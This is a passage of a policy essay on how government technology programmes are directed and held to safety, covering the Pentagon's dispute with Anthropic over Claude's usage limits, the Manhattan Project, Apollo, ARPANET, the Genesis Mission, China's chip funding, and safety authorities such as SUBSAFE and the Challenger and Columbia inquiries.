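Replacing an AI supplier costs much more than a new licence. Contractors that had built Claude into their products told the court they would have to re-engineer those products to keep their Pentagon contracts. The January strategy sensibly requires programme managers to buy future systems with published interfaces between their parts, so that another company can replace one part without the original contractor's help. Easier replacement would also give the Pentagon less reason to threaten a supplier.

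The dispute may also convince other suppliers that it is too risky to ask how the military uses their models. When an Anthropic executive asked how a contractor had used Claude, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust. Officials do need to know that a supplier won't interrupt an operation, but a developer that can't see how the military uses its model has to ask.

### In the contract, the model or the law

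A contract is the quickest way to set a safety limit, and negotiators can fit the limit to a particular model's weaknesses, but it is hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see into the Pentagon's systems, so it would have learned of a breach only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a journalist had revealed it. When the Pentagon changes suppliers, the limit ends with the old contract, and the new contract contains the lawful-use clause.

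Developers can instead train a limit into the model, which then works even on a network they can't see. But a model often has too little information about its situation to apply the limit correctly. A request to identify a vehicle in a photograph looks the same whether a person or a machine will decide to fire at the vehicle. The model may help with something its developer forbids, or refuse something harmless. If the Pentagon replaces the model, the limit is lost too, and testers have to find out what the new one will refuse. The appeals court's reasoning could also expose developers who use this method to the supply chain label, because the majority's concern was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training.

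The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that Americans' protection from surveillance shouldn't depend on which company won a contract. Only a law binds every supplier and stays in force when the Pentagon replaces one, and voters can remove the people who made it. But a clause allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Anthropic's complaint was that the law on surveillance has gaps.

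The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires commanders and operators to keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The wording of the January strategy might also allow the Barrier Removal Board to waive parts of the directive, because they are not in a statute. Only Congress could set a limit that binds the Pentagon as well as its suppliers, and Congress acts slowly and may not act at all.

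Whether the government may use AI to watch its own citizens is a legal question, however well the model works, but Anthropic's other limit raised a partly technical one: whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The Pentagon could answer this with an acceptance test, setting a maximum error rate for each military use and forbidding that use until a model passes. It would own the test, so it could give the same one to Claude's replacement.

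## Who sets the direction: committees, single heads and programme managers

Pete Hegseth used a six-page memo to change what the Pentagon wanted from its AI suppliers. Few people in a state-run programme can change its direction so quickly. Often one official chooses the goal, another controls the money and a third decides which factories get scarce materials. A programme can lose years while these officials wait for each other, or because one person holds all these powers and picks the wrong goal.

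### The report in Briggs's files

The American atomic programme began in October 1939 as the Uranium Committee. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The committee could advise the president and hand out small research contracts, but it could not build a factory or take scientists away from other war work. Its first grant was $6,000 to buy materials for reactor experiments. Ord considers the committee badly run as well as underfunded, and thinks it held the programme back for three years, half the war.

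In July 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee finished a report concluding that a uranium bomb was possible and might be ready by the end of 1943. The British sent the report to Washington and got no reply, so Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in their programme, flew over to find out why. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Oliphant bypassed Briggs and told Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, and both men then pressed officials in Washington to act. President Roosevelt heard the British findings on 9 October and agreed to speed up the research.

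Briggs's filing therefore delayed the Americans by about three months at most. They lost far more time by not considering a fast-neutron bomb for two years, and Briggs wasn't solely to blame for that. His committee mostly paid for work on reactors, and nobody on it had the job of finding out whether a bomb would work.

The MAUD Committee had the same job and took 15 months, so committees are not always slow. Most of its members were physicists working on the problem, whereas Briggs had started with two military weapons officers. In 1940 American officials also barred foreign-born scientists from his committee for security reasons, which kept out Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Britain had similar worries about Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the refugees who had worked out how a fast-neutron bomb could function, but put them on a technical subcommittee.

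### Groves, his budget and his priority rating

The American programme spent $15 million before Groves took charge and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. Replacing a committee with one strong manager explains only part of that increase.

In June 1942, three months before Groves arrived, Roosevelt approved a plan to spend about $90 million over the following year, six times what the programme had spent since 1939. The Army had also put a single officer, Colonel James Marshall, in charge of construction. Marshall made slow progress. The project's priority rating was too low to get materials ahead of other war work, and he delayed buying the site at Oak Ridge until the scientists had better evidence that their methods would work.

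Groves took over on 17 September. Within two days he had approved the purchase of the site and won the right to claim top priority for the project's orders. By Groves's own account, the head of the War Production Board refused the priority rating at first, and gave in when Groves threatened to tell the president that the board would not cooperate. The threat worked only because Roosevelt already wanted the bomb.

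Groves answered to a committee as well. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, suggested seven or nine members, and Groves argued successfully for three. Within the limits the committee set, he could choose contractors and move money between methods. In June 1944 he approved the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and it began operating less than three months later.

Marshall and Groves are the best available comparison because they managed the same project for the same president within a few months of each other. The comparison suggests that Groves's drive saved time, but it is a weak test because Marshall had only three months and a poor priority rating. In 1940, $1.8 billion would not have bought a bomb, because nobody had built a reactor or knew which method of separating uranium would work. A few million dollars for research might have helped a great deal, and a committee could have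 spent the money well if it had known which questions the research needed to answer.

### Rival bureaus and the Moon

NASA had one goal in the 1960s and clear authority to choose how to reach it. Its most important early choice was the route to the Moon. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre wanted to join spacecraft together in Earth orbit before they left for the Moon. John Houbolt, an engineer at another NASA centre, preferred to leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander, a plan that would need only one large rocket. After months of argument, von Braun accepted Houbolt's plan in June 1962, and NASA headquarters adopted it in July. The president's science adviser still objected, but NASA's head, James Webb, kept to the decision, and from then on every contractor was building for the same plan.

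The Soviet Union did not formally approve a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy proposed one. It had no equivalent of NASA, so the work went to design bureaus, state organisations in which a chief designer developed rockets or aircraft and competed for the favour of ministers and party leaders. Sergei Korolev's bureau got the landing, and Vladimir Chelomei's got a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon.

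Korolev wanted Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, to build the engines for his N1 rocket, but they disagreed about fuel and Glushko refused. Korolev turned to a bureau that made aircraft engines. It had little experience with rockets and could not supply very large engines, so the N1's first stage needed 30 engines, compared with five on the Saturn V's.

Direction also depended on who was in power. Chelomei lost his main patron when Nikita Khrushchev was ousted in October 1964. A year later the government moved much of the work on the flight around the Moon to Korolev's bureau, which was already struggling with the Moon landing project. Korolev died in January 1966.

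The N1 flew four times between 1969 and 1972, without a crew, and failed every time. To save time and money, the programme had never built a stand for firing the whole first stage on the ground, like the one NASA used for the Saturn V. According to Russian accounts, the landing programme had spent about 3.6 billion roubles by the start of 1973, though that figure cannot be reliably converted into dollars. The government stopped the work in 1974.

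A united programme might have failed too, given the late start, the tighter budget and the missing test stand. Rival bureaus had also put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and Chelomei's Proton rocket stayed in use for more than half a century. Rivalry seems to have done the most harm when a project was too big for any one bureau. The Manhattan Project also ran several methods at once, but Groves controlled all of them and could feed one plant's product into another, whereas nobody below the top of the Soviet government could make Glushko work for Korolev.

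### A million dollars for a network

Individual programme managers at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, controlled fairly small sums but needed very few people's approval to spend them. In 1962 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, became the first head of ARPA's computing office and began funding universities to make computers easier to use directly. He let the researchers decide most of the details.

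Robert Taylor, who later ran the same office, had three terminals beside his desk, each connected to a different computer with its own commands. He wanted one network that could reach them all. In 1966 he took the idea to ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, who gave him a million dollars from a missile defence project. Taylor remembered the conversation lasting 20 minutes, although the two had probably discussed the idea before.

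Bolt Beranek and Newman won the contract to build the network's switching computers and delivered the first in about nine months. ARPA left much of the software to the universities. Graduate students wrote many of the rules for exchanging data between computers, and circulated them as "Requests for Comments" so that anyone on the project could suggest improvements. By the end of 1969 the network, ARPANET, linked four sites.

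ARPA funded the ARPANET so that researchers could share expensive computers. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a program for sending messages between machines, though nobody had asked for one. Within about two years, email made up most of the network's traffic. An official who insisted on the original purpose might have treated email as a misuse of the network.

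The same office also made expensive mistakes. It paid for ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that was planned to cost $8 million but ended up costing $31 million for a quarter of the planned machine, which did not work reliably until 1975. ARPA could tolerate mistakes because most of its projects were small and a new programme manager could drop those a predecessor had started. The freedom to drop projects also makes it hard to sustain work that needs ten years.

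### Three plans for better computers

In the next two decades, governments tried three much more detailed plans for computing. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme began a year later, partly in response, and aimed to put machine intelligence into weapons. The Soviet Union had already decided to copy IBM's System/360, an American family of computers.

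| | ARPANET | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation | Soviet Unified System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | From 1966 | 1983–1993 | 1982–1992 | Decided 1967–1969 |
| Goal | Link different computers | AI for a vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval battle planning | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Standard machines that run IBM software |
| Money | $1 million to start | About $1 billion | About 54 billion yen, or $400 million | No reliable total |
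| Who could change course | Programme managers | The agency's director and office heads | The trade ministry and the project's institute | Ministers, in agreement with allied countries |
| Result | The basis of the internet | Better parallel computers, but no machine intelligence | Working prototypes with few buyers | A common standard, years behind IBM |

Strategic Computing's managers published a schedule in which progress in chips, vision and reasoning would arrive in time for each military demonstration. The schedule was too optimistic, and research fell behind it. In 1985 a self-driving vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at walking pace, a real achievement but far from the cross-country scout the Army wanted. With another demonstration always due, its builders had good reason to make the vehicle work on the test track, even if the solution would be useless elsewhere. The managers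 could still abandon the parts that failed. From 1987 a new office head cut the AI work sharply, and the agency later put more money into parallel computing, which was going better.

The managers of the Fifth Generation project had less room to change their minds. They decided early on to use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Researchers on loan from Japanese companies spent ten years designing special hardware and software for it. They built the machines, but ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few customers needed special ones. The trade ministry reviewed the project in stages and could have stopped it, but changing the central idea would have meant starting again. The project did give Japan trained researchers and software that it released for free, and it cost a modest amount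 by the standards of state programmes.

Soviet officials' decision to copy IBM was more reasonable than it now looks. Soviet factories made many types of computer that could not run each other's programs, and good software was scarce. A copy of the System/360 would let the country use the huge library of programs that IBM and its customers had already written. Opponents included Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, one of the best Soviet computers. They warned that engineers who copied a finished machine would always be years behind. Some preferred to work with the British company ICL, which was willing to cooperate.

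IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet copies went into production around 1972, when IBM was already selling its successor. Soviet factories struggled to make good chips, so an original design might have fallen behind too. But the decision to copy IBM took money and engineers away from the people most likely to produce an original design. It was also very hard to reverse, because factories in several allied countries had agreed to make parts of the same computer family.

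In these programmes, mistakes that were harder to undo did more damage. A programme manager at ARPA who backed a bad idea usually lost a few million dollars, whereas a Soviet minister who did so committed most of an industry to it.

### A test with Air Force grants

These programmes differed in too many ways to prove that officials should leave more choices to researchers. The US Air Force provided a better test in 2018, when it began running two kinds of competition for small firms at the same time. In a conventional competition, officials name the technology they want, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In an open one, a firm can propose anything it thinks the Air Force might need.

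Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, measured how winning each kind of award affected a firm. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms that scored just above the cutoff for an award with firms that scored just below it. Three officials score each application, and the available budget determines the cutoff. Firms just above and just below it are very similar, so if they do very differently afterwards, the award is the likely cause. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with.

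The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The study followed them until January 2023:

| Later outcome for the firm | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business scheme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No effect |
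| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Highly original patent | Up 7 points | No effect |
| More small-business awards | No effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

Open awards had a large effect on military contracts, equal to 69% of the average rate for all the firms. This is more striking because an open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, while a conventional one paid $150,000 for nine. Conventional awards seem mainly to have helped firms win further small-business awards, an outcome officials wanted to avoid. Some firms live on such awards without producing anything the military buys.

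Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, which might explain the competitions' success. But when Howell and colleagues compared firms of similar age, size and technology, the results barely changed. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was less certain. Conventional awards also led to more patents when officials had described the topic less narrowly. The way officials set the topic therefore seems to matter in itself.

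The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the margins of error are wide. A later contract might also be for a different product from the one the award paid for. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee for the research, so they had closer ties to the customer than most academics. Still, the study's design makes it hard for any preference they had for the reform to produce these results.

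The study covers cheap, early work by small firms on unclassified projects, and its lessons may not apply to a submarine or a Moon rocket, whose parts all have to fit together. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that open competitions suit technologies that have civilian customers and that engineers can build in separate parts. Many uses of AI fit that description, but a single huge training run fits it much less well, because a team can't follow hundreds of different proposals when training one model.

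### Who directs the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme of AI for science, combines all three arrangements. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) likens the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order put the energy secretary in charge of carrying it out and gave the president's science adviser general leadership of the mission across the government. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs it.

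The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, which the science adviser could then expand with other agencies. Officials must review the list every year. They also had 270 days to try to show that the mission's shared computing platform worked for at least one challenge. These deadlines make it harder for officials to leave a report unused, and the yearly review gives them a regular chance to drop a bad goal.

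The US Department of Energy's list of challenges for the Genesis Mission grew to 26, from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and that the department's main call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. The paper recommends choosing a few goals with measurable results. It praises the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

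IFP admits that a shorter list would cause political trouble. Each national laboratory works on different problems, so some would lose out, and members of Congress from their states might then oppose the whole mission. This probably helps explain why the list is so long. Most of the challenges grew out of projects the laboratories were already running.

IFP's advice to narrow the goals need not conflict with the Air Force study, because officials can choose a definite result and still leave the method open, as ARPA did with its network. An official who asks for reactors at half the operating cost, for example, has set a clear goal without telling engineers which kind of AI to use.

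### Nine months to show results

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) described two kinds of award. Phase I awards were to pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply for either, and those that did well in Phase I could compete for Phase II later.

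In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or fewer than 6%. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection did not guarantee money, because the department could still cancel during negotiations.

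The largest award went to Prometheus, a nuclear project that gets $60 million over three years, four times the advertised maximum. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory leads the project. In October the Department of Energy announced 12 more Phase II awards totalling $159 million, for work including a computer model of a fusion machine and AI that designs enzymes.

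Prometheus was the only Phase II project among the 278, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article adds that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of the projects to reach the next phase. If so, about 28 of more than 5,000 applicants, or roughly one in 180, will go from Phase I to a large award. Some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research, and that teams will choose work that produces quick results.

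A hypothetical calculation gives that worry some support. Suppose that 30 of the 277 Phase I projects deserve a large award, and that after nine months reviewers judge each project correctly 80% of the time. They will recognise 24 of the 30 good projects but also wrongly favour about 49 of the other 247. If they then pick 28 at random from those 73, only about nine will be good. If waiting longer raised their accuracy to 95%, about 20 of the 28 would be good. When good projects are rare, even fairly reliable reviewers will choose many bad ones.

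Short awards do have advantages. AI models improve so quickly that a team with a fixed ten-year plan could, like the Fifth Generation researchers, end up with special tools that ordinary ones have overtaken. Nine months was also long enough to build ARPANET's first switching computer, although that was an engineering job with a clear specification and ARPA had been planning the network for more than two years. The department could use nine-month reviews for software tools and give longer awards to basic research. It could also let unsuccessful Phase I teams apply again, so that one early misjudgement would not end a good project.

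### A director without a budget

Gil can set priorities and choose projects, but he has less control over money than Groves had. The executive order made nearly everything depend on funding from Congress. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the order committed no funds. The first $320 million of awards included projects that the department had opened to applicants in 2024, before the mission existed. IFP found that most of the mission's money came from the department's regular science budget, while a tax and spending law of July 2025 added $150 million for civilian AI and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency.

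For fiscal year 2027 the president asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, which would support the mission. When IFP wrote, before the July awards, the House of Representatives had signalled that it would not provide the money and the Senate had not decided. Gil told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress spent more on research and passed a law to establish it (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November he was still asking for more money (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026).

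The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) makes the mission look much better funded. That total covers several agencies, including NASA, each with its own leaders and priorities. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's top science official told Congress on the day of the announcement that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If overall funding is shrinking, more money for AI probably means less for other research. According to Zhang, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

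It is also unclear how anyone will know whether the mission has met its goal of doubling scientific productivity. When Congress asked how he would judge progress, Gil listed computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models and whether scientists were using them. These are sensible measures, but the department could improve all of them without producing more discoveries. Groves's success was easier to judge, because everyone could tell whether the bomb had worked.

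### China's targets and its companies

Competition with China is one of the main arguments for the mission. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes China as matching the United States, and sometimes leading it, in scientific publications, research facilities and AI tools for discovery. The Chinese state directs technology more openly than the American government does, but it has used different methods for AI and for chips.

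In AI, China's government has mostly set goals and let companies compete. A 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030. Later that year the science ministry chose a "national team" of companies and gave each a field, such as driverless cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Officials did not predict that DeepSeek, which was not on the team, would become one of the country's most influential AI developers, but they did not stop companies outside the team from competing. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that was cheap to run.

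The state has directly spent far more on chips. Since 2014 a national investment fund has raised three rounds of capital worth about 687 billion yuan, or $95 billion. The government wanted Chinese companies to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025, but outside estimates of the real share are much lower. Provinces and cities also backed their own chip companies, much as Soviet ministers backed rival design bureaus. One company in Wuhan planned to invest 128 billion yuan but collapsed without making a chip. In 2022 the authorities investigated several of the national fund's managers for corruption.

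The money also achieved things that private investors probably would not have paid for. In 2023 SMIC, a state-backed company, was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones despite American export controls. Those controls make the spending easier to justify, because a country that can't buy the best chips may need to make its own even at a loss. But the 70% target was a poor guide to which companies deserved the money.

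The two policies can conflict. Press reports in August 2025 said that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. According to the reports, the training runs kept failing and the company went back to chips from the American firm Nvidia, which delayed the model. DeepSeek did not confirm this. If the reports are accurate, officials slowed one of their best AI companies to help a chip maker, but DeepSeek could at least switch back when training failed.

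## Independent safety authority inside a programme

Anyone who can change a programme's direction can usually also overrule the engineers who think it is unsafe. To prevent this, an independent safety authority can stop or refuse work on safety grounds and does not answer to the people responsible for schedule and cost.

### What independence requires

A safety body needs its own budget, because otherwise the managers it checks decide how much checking to buy. It needs experts who can redo the designers' calculations, because otherwise it has to take the designers' word for them. It also needs to see the data without asking permission, and to have the power to stop work by withholding approval until it is satisfied.

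A government can keep an oversight body in place but deny it the staff, authority or information it needs. The Pentagon's test office lost at least half its civilian staff in 2025, and it never had the power to block production. The cost analysts responsible for checking the A-12 programme had no access to its reports for two years. Once they could read them, they recognised the overrun in a day.

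A safety body that lacks one power can be ineffective even if it has all the others. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps: finding the money to examine a hazard, getting the data, understanding them and winning the argument that follows. It then stops the hazard 66% of the time. If its chance of winning the argument falls to 10%, it stops the hazard only 7% of the time, even though its experts are as good as before.

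### Rickover's reactors

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, designs the reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, oversees their construction, trains their operators and decides whether the reactors are safe. Because it judges the safety of its own designs, it does not fit the definition of an independent safety authority. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer who became an admiral, ran it from 1949 to 1982.

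Rickover held one post in the Navy and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, so in effect he could approve his own requests. The arrangement also protected him, since a superior in one organisation could not easily overrule him without involving the other. When the Navy tried to retire him in 1953, his supporters in Congress blocked the move.

Rickover's office also worked quickly. In June 1953 it ran a full-size prototype reactor on land in Idaho for long enough to have powered a submarine across the Atlantic, and in January 1955 the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea. Rickover interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. He kept representatives in shipyards and laboratories who reported to him instead of to the local managers.

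When Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order giving later directors of Naval Reactors eight-year terms, and Congress later put this into law. Most military officers change jobs every two or three years, but a director of Naval Reactors is likely to still be in the post when a hurried decision goes wrong.

Radiant (2026), a company the Navy has chosen to supply a small reactor for one of its bases, gives the Navy's record as more than 7,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, where a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. The world's commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had five severe core accidents, one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan. At that rate, the Navy could have expected about two accidents, with about a 15% chance of none. The record is very good, but it is not enough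 on its own to show that Rickover's methods produced it.

The Soviet navy provides better evidence, because it put similar reactors in submarines and had several fatal accidents. In 1961 the cooling failed on the submarine K-19, and eight of the crew died of radiation exposure within weeks. In 1985 a refuelling accident near Vladivostok killed ten people. Soviet designs and shipyards differed in other ways too, but these accidents show that naval reactors are not inherently safe.

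### Thresher and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry thought that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had damaged electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first.

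The shipyard tested 145 of *Thresher*'s roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found that about 14% were below standard, but it did not test the rest. If the others were no better, the submarine sailed with about 400 bad joints.

Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Engineers first mark every part that matters to either aim, such as the hull, the seawater pipes and the ballast system. For each part, the shipyard must produce records of the design, material, workmanship and tests. It must show that a weld is sound with a measurement that someone else can check, rather than an engineer's opinion.

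Auditors examine these records before the submarine's first sea trials, and the Navy certifies the submarine for full depth only after the trials. Whenever a yard later opens a certified part, even to replace a few bolts, it must document the work and prove again that the part is sound. If the records are missing, the submarine loses its certification for that part, even if the part has no defect.

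A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety office audits whether the shipyard has met them. The manager can choose among designs that the technical authority accepts but can't waive a requirement to save time.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Scorpion* was not certified because the Navy had postponed its full SUBSAFE work to get it back to sea sooner, but nobody has established why it sank.

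Many of those 16 were primitive boats, which makes the older record look worse. A fairer comparison starts in 1945. In the 18 years to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines: one to a fire, one to a collision, and *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it, since it was never meant to prevent fires or collisions.

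The programme depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on at least 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. The auditors accepted the paperwork throughout. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021, and the Navy spent heavily on checking the submarines.

### Why one office could do both jobs

Naval Reactors both built reactors and judged their safety, an arrangement that SUBSAFE was designed to avoid. This worked partly because the office could not pass its mistakes on to anyone else. It was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and sailors it had trained slept near the reactors. An accident in a foreign port might have ended the programme.

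Rickover also had less reason than most builders to cut corners. The Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water for months and would pay almost any price for them, so the reactors did not have to compete with coal. The office tried a sodium-cooled reactor in one submarine, replaced it, and then kept to water-cooled designs that it understood. Outsiders also checked its work. The Atomic Energy Commission's expert committee on reactor safety reviewed new designs, and the civilian regulator still does, although Naval Reactors doesn't need a licence from it.

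The arrangement had weaknesses. Under the reactor rules of 1963, *Thresher*'s crew could not quickly restart the reactor or draw much steam from it after it shut down. These rules protected the reactor but may have deprived the crew of their last chance to drive the submarine to the surface. Rickover's office afterwards introduced a faster restart. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built many of the submarines. The gifts may not have influenced him much, since he had fought the company bitterly over its costs, but for years nobody with authority over him stopped him from accepting them.

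Another government could copy the eight-year term, the direct reporting and the lifelong responsibility, but would find it harder to provide a customer with as much money and patience, or to be sure of appointing someone like Rickover.

### The night before Challenger

NASA had safety offices in January 1986, but nobody from them took part in the argument over whether to launch the shuttle *Challenger*.

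Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the company. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several flights. After serious damage in 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, formally barred launches until engineers had dealt with the problem, but then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

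On 27 January forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. Thiokol's engineers knew that cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. The worst leak so far had come on the coldest launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C).

The main telephone conference, linking Utah, Alabama and the launch site, began at about 8.45 pm. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy pointed out that O-rings had also leaked on a warm day, and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

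At about 10.30 pm Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated the case against launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Lund changed his vote.

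At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay, but the Marshall managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute.

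*Challenger* took off at 11.38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C). A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their charts concentrated on the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. A presidential commission led by William Rogers later added the undamaged flights. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. A reviewer who was not involved in the argument and had an hour to study the full data might well have noticed this pattern.

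Lund told the commission that NASA normally required Thiokol to prove it was ready to fly, but that night the company had to prove it wasn't. Investigators found that the same reversal had occurred before Starliner's crewed flight 38 years later.

### What the Rogers Commission changed

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of quality and reliability reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. At NASA headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, two of whom spent part of their time on the shuttle's safety and reliability. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Over the whole programme,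 NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68.

The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety throughout the agency. It also wanted outside experts to oversee the redesign of the joint. NASA created the office that summer, added a third O-ring and heaters to the joint, and flew again in September 1988, after a gap of 32 months.

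The new office was less powerful than the commission had intended. Safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, so the programme could decide how much safety work it needed.

### The pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights. In October 2002 a piece had dented part of a booster, and managers had let the next shuttle fly before anyone had solved the problem.

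NASA's film analysts saw the impact the next day, but their cameras could not show whether it had damaged the wing. Over the following days, engineers made three separate requests for pictures from military satellites or telescopes. The requests came from the head of the film analysts, a contractor's manager, and Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage.

On 22 January a NASA manager telephoned the military, which began to look into the request for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed them. She asked several colleagues but not the damage team. None of those she asked said they needed the pictures, and NASA cancelled the request. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own channel, so managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but did not need them.

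The damage team was told that it had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, but it needed the pictures to show that the wing was in danger. It relied instead on a computer model tested only on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller. Rocha wrote an angry email about the refusal but did not send it. Safety officers attended the meetings but did not press the issue.

*Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February as it returned, killing its seven astronauts. Investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The pictures might have saved lives. NASA told investigators that if managers had understood the damage within the first few days, they might just have been able to launch another shuttle to rescue the crew, though the mission would have been dangerous.

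The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, studied Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models. It recommended an engineering authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It also recommended that the headquarters safety office control the shuttle's safety staff directly, with its own funding.

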